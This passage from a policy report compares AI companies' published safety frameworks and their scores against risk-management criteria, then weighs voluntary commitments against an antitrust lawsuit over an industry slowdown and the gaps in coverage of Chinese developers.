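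Graders give each criterion a mark from A to F. An A means only marginal improvements are possible and the company's effort clearly matches the stakes, while an F means almost every part needs work. Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to grade: a survey of outside researchers, a Delphi study (in which experts grade separately, discuss their reasons and then revise their grades), or an audit with access to confidential information and key staff. They illustrate the method with made-up frameworks and do not grade any real ones.

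The criteria can conflict. Anthropic's old promise to pause would probably have scored well for credibility but badly for feasibility, since Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the next security standard in time. The current policy is easier to follow but commits the company to less. The rubric doesn't weight the criteria, so two graders could agree on every score and still disagree about which version is better.

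### Scores for the twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the practice and up to 100% if it met the highest standard. Firm commitments scored higher than wording such as "we may consider".

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so companies could have improved a lot without inventing anything new.

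| Area | Median | Best company | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | Meta and OpenAI, 27–28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

Governance has the strongest practices to copy, perhaps because companies can borrow them from banks and other established industries. Stelling and colleagues call risk analysis the weakest area, where even a company that copied the best practices would score only 39%. However, the typical company scored slightly lower on identifying risks than on analyzing them.

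Some of the narrower results are more informative:

- Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for their procedures for deciding whether to go ahead with a model.
- Nine scored zero for looking for previously unknown kinds of risk, and none scored above 10%.
- All scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept.
- The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.
- No company committed to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

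Companies had therefore written down how they would reach a decision in more detail than the level of risk they would accept.

### What the scores leave out

The scores for how well companies keep general pledges (53%) and how well they write frameworks (18%) are not directly comparable, because the two studies used different standards. Wang and colleagues looked for any adequate public evidence of fairly broad practices. Stelling and colleagues used a deliberately demanding standard from industries with decades of experience and scored only the text of each framework.

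A company might get full marks for defining a threshold precisely, even if the threshold is much too high. It might also score well and then ignore its own document. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model report, despite promising to share evaluation results. A company with strong private practices but a short public document would score badly.

The choice of evidence affects the ranking too. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind in this study, but AI Lab Watch, which used a broader set of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether the scoring was too generous.

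Scores are probably most useful for following one company over time. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout its framework and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. In the September 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind removed a numerical example, a doubling of the rate of progress, from its threshold for AI research and used "substantially accelerating" instead. Both companies lost points for these changes, which a reader of only the latest version would miss.

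The scores are now out of date, especially for Anthropic. The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and METR's *Published company policies* lists five later versions. Anthropic has dropped its broad promise to pause but added Risk Reports and outside reviews, so its total score could now be higher or lower. It has also agreed not to veto METR's reports on its models, which partly addresses the criterion on which every company scored zero. OpenAI now has a second framework, written for the new laws.

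### The best case for voluntary commitments

Governments can obtain voluntary commitments quickly. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (September 2023) presented the pledges as steps companies could take "now" while the government worked on regulation. California's law took effect about two and a half years after the first pledges, by which time companies had released and replaced several generations of models. Voluntary commitments can also remain in place after a change of government. President Biden's executive order on AI was later rescinded, but the pledges were not formally withdrawn.

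Companies can also correct their own rules quickly, as Anthropic did with its threshold for AI research, and lawmakers can then copy what works. California's law and the EU's Code both use capability thresholds and published frameworks, which companies had already tried.

The Seoul commitments provide the best evidence that a voluntary commitment can lead more companies to adopt a practice. In 2024, Alaga and colleagues counted four companies with a published framework, and by the end of 2025 there were 12. The commitments set a deadline, and Meta presented its framework as fulfilling them, though some companies might have published frameworks anyway because customers and lawmakers were starting to expect them.

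### The best case against them

A company that judges its own compliance can interpret its promises generously. Meta said it had kept its White House promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its reward programme for people who find security flaws, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems.

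Voluntary promises are also least reliable when keeping them would put a developer at a competitive disadvantage. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, which suggests that they did not expect their employers' policies to be enough.

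Some frameworks allow for this competitive pressure in their rules. OpenAI's clause about careless rivals is one example. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also lets the company consider how much risk its model adds compared with competitors' models. Meta's threshold applies to a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, which Stelling and colleagues interpret as a comparison with other models. If they are right, two companies could release equally dangerous models, each claiming that its own was not unique.

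Finally, a company can decline to sign, or sign and then not publish what it promised. Voluntary commitments tend to attract companies that already care about safety or their reputation, but how easily an attacker can get help may depend most on the least careful developer.

### Why joint commitments may be illegal

Competitive pressure would be easier to resist if all the leading developers agreed to slow down. In the United States, however, such an agreement could violate the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Rivals that agree to delay their products may be depriving customers of the benefits of competition, though each company can still decide on its own to delay.

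On 18 September 2026, four people who subscribe to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had made such an agreement. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs place most of the alleged coordination on 12 September. That day, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported his proposals. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

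Amodei had anticipated the problem, writing that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin its safety work. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public remarks, so both statements are now part of the case.

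The public remarks seem to be weak evidence of an agreement, because executives can support the same idea without promising one another anything. But the lawsuit could discourage cooperation before a court rules on it. A joint plan with exact limits, dates and penalties would be a better safety commitment than a vague plan, but it would also give the plaintiffs much better evidence of an agreement.

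The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. The White House and Seoul commitments were probably legally safer than a pact on speed, because governments arranged them and each company made promises about its own testing and safeguards without agreeing on a shared pace. The "common limits" on capability that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026 would be much closer to what the plaintiffs are challenging.

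Companies are unlikely to get a broad antitrust exemption soon. Gold (2026) reported in September that some senators had tried to create one (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as an attempt to protect themselves from competition (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

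Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from officials would help. Companies could, for instance, ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that restrict competition.

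Another expert doubted that officials could weigh safety benefits against harm to competition at all, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. In that case, the Court rejected public safety as a justification for engineers' ban on competitive bidding. The precedent is a serious obstacle to a pact whose main purpose is to slow competition. It matters less for sharing test methods or information about jailbreaks, which need not restrict what anyone sells. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to cooperate on safety than the debate over a waiver suggests.

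The antitrust problem strengthens the case for legal limits on development, because companies would not need to agree on a limit among themselves if Congress set the same one for every developer.

### How far either approach reaches in China

No Chinese company made the White House pledges. Three signed the Seoul commitments. Zhipu AI was one of the original 16 signatories, and 01.AI and Minimax joined later. By December 2025, 12 of the other 17 signatories had published a framework, but none of these three had. Stelling and colleagues add that Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework.

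Those findings are a year old, and any of the five companies may have published a framework since. A company without one may still test its models privately or follow rules set by the Chinese government. But the findings show that signing a commitment at an international summit did not ensure that a company published a framework on time.

Alibaba and DeepSeek are especially important because both have released model weights for anyone to download. In the invented example of 20 attacks a year, a leading model without safeguards adds 0.1 successful attacks. A downloadable model that is half as helpful would still add 0.05, which is 50 times the tolerance of 0.001. That risk could remain just as high even if American companies followed their own policies perfectly.

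The new laws could apply to some Chinese developers, but they leave large gaps. Alibaba easily meets SB 53's revenue threshold, but a smaller developer might not, and a company that trains its models efficiently could stay below the law's compute threshold. The EU's AI Act has a lower compute threshold and applies to models on the European market wherever the developer is based.

Even where a law applies, officials may struggle to collect a fine from a company with few assets in their territory. The EU can restrict a model's sale, which gives developers that want European customers a reason to comply, but it has much less influence over developers that give their model weights away.

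An agreement between governments could cover Chinese developers more fully, because China could enforce the rules on its own companies. The Seoul commitments allowed for such an agreement by asking companies to seek their home governments' input on thresholds and to align those thresholds with relevant international agreements. Because each company would consult its own government, American and Chinese companies could follow the same procedure and still set very different thresholds.
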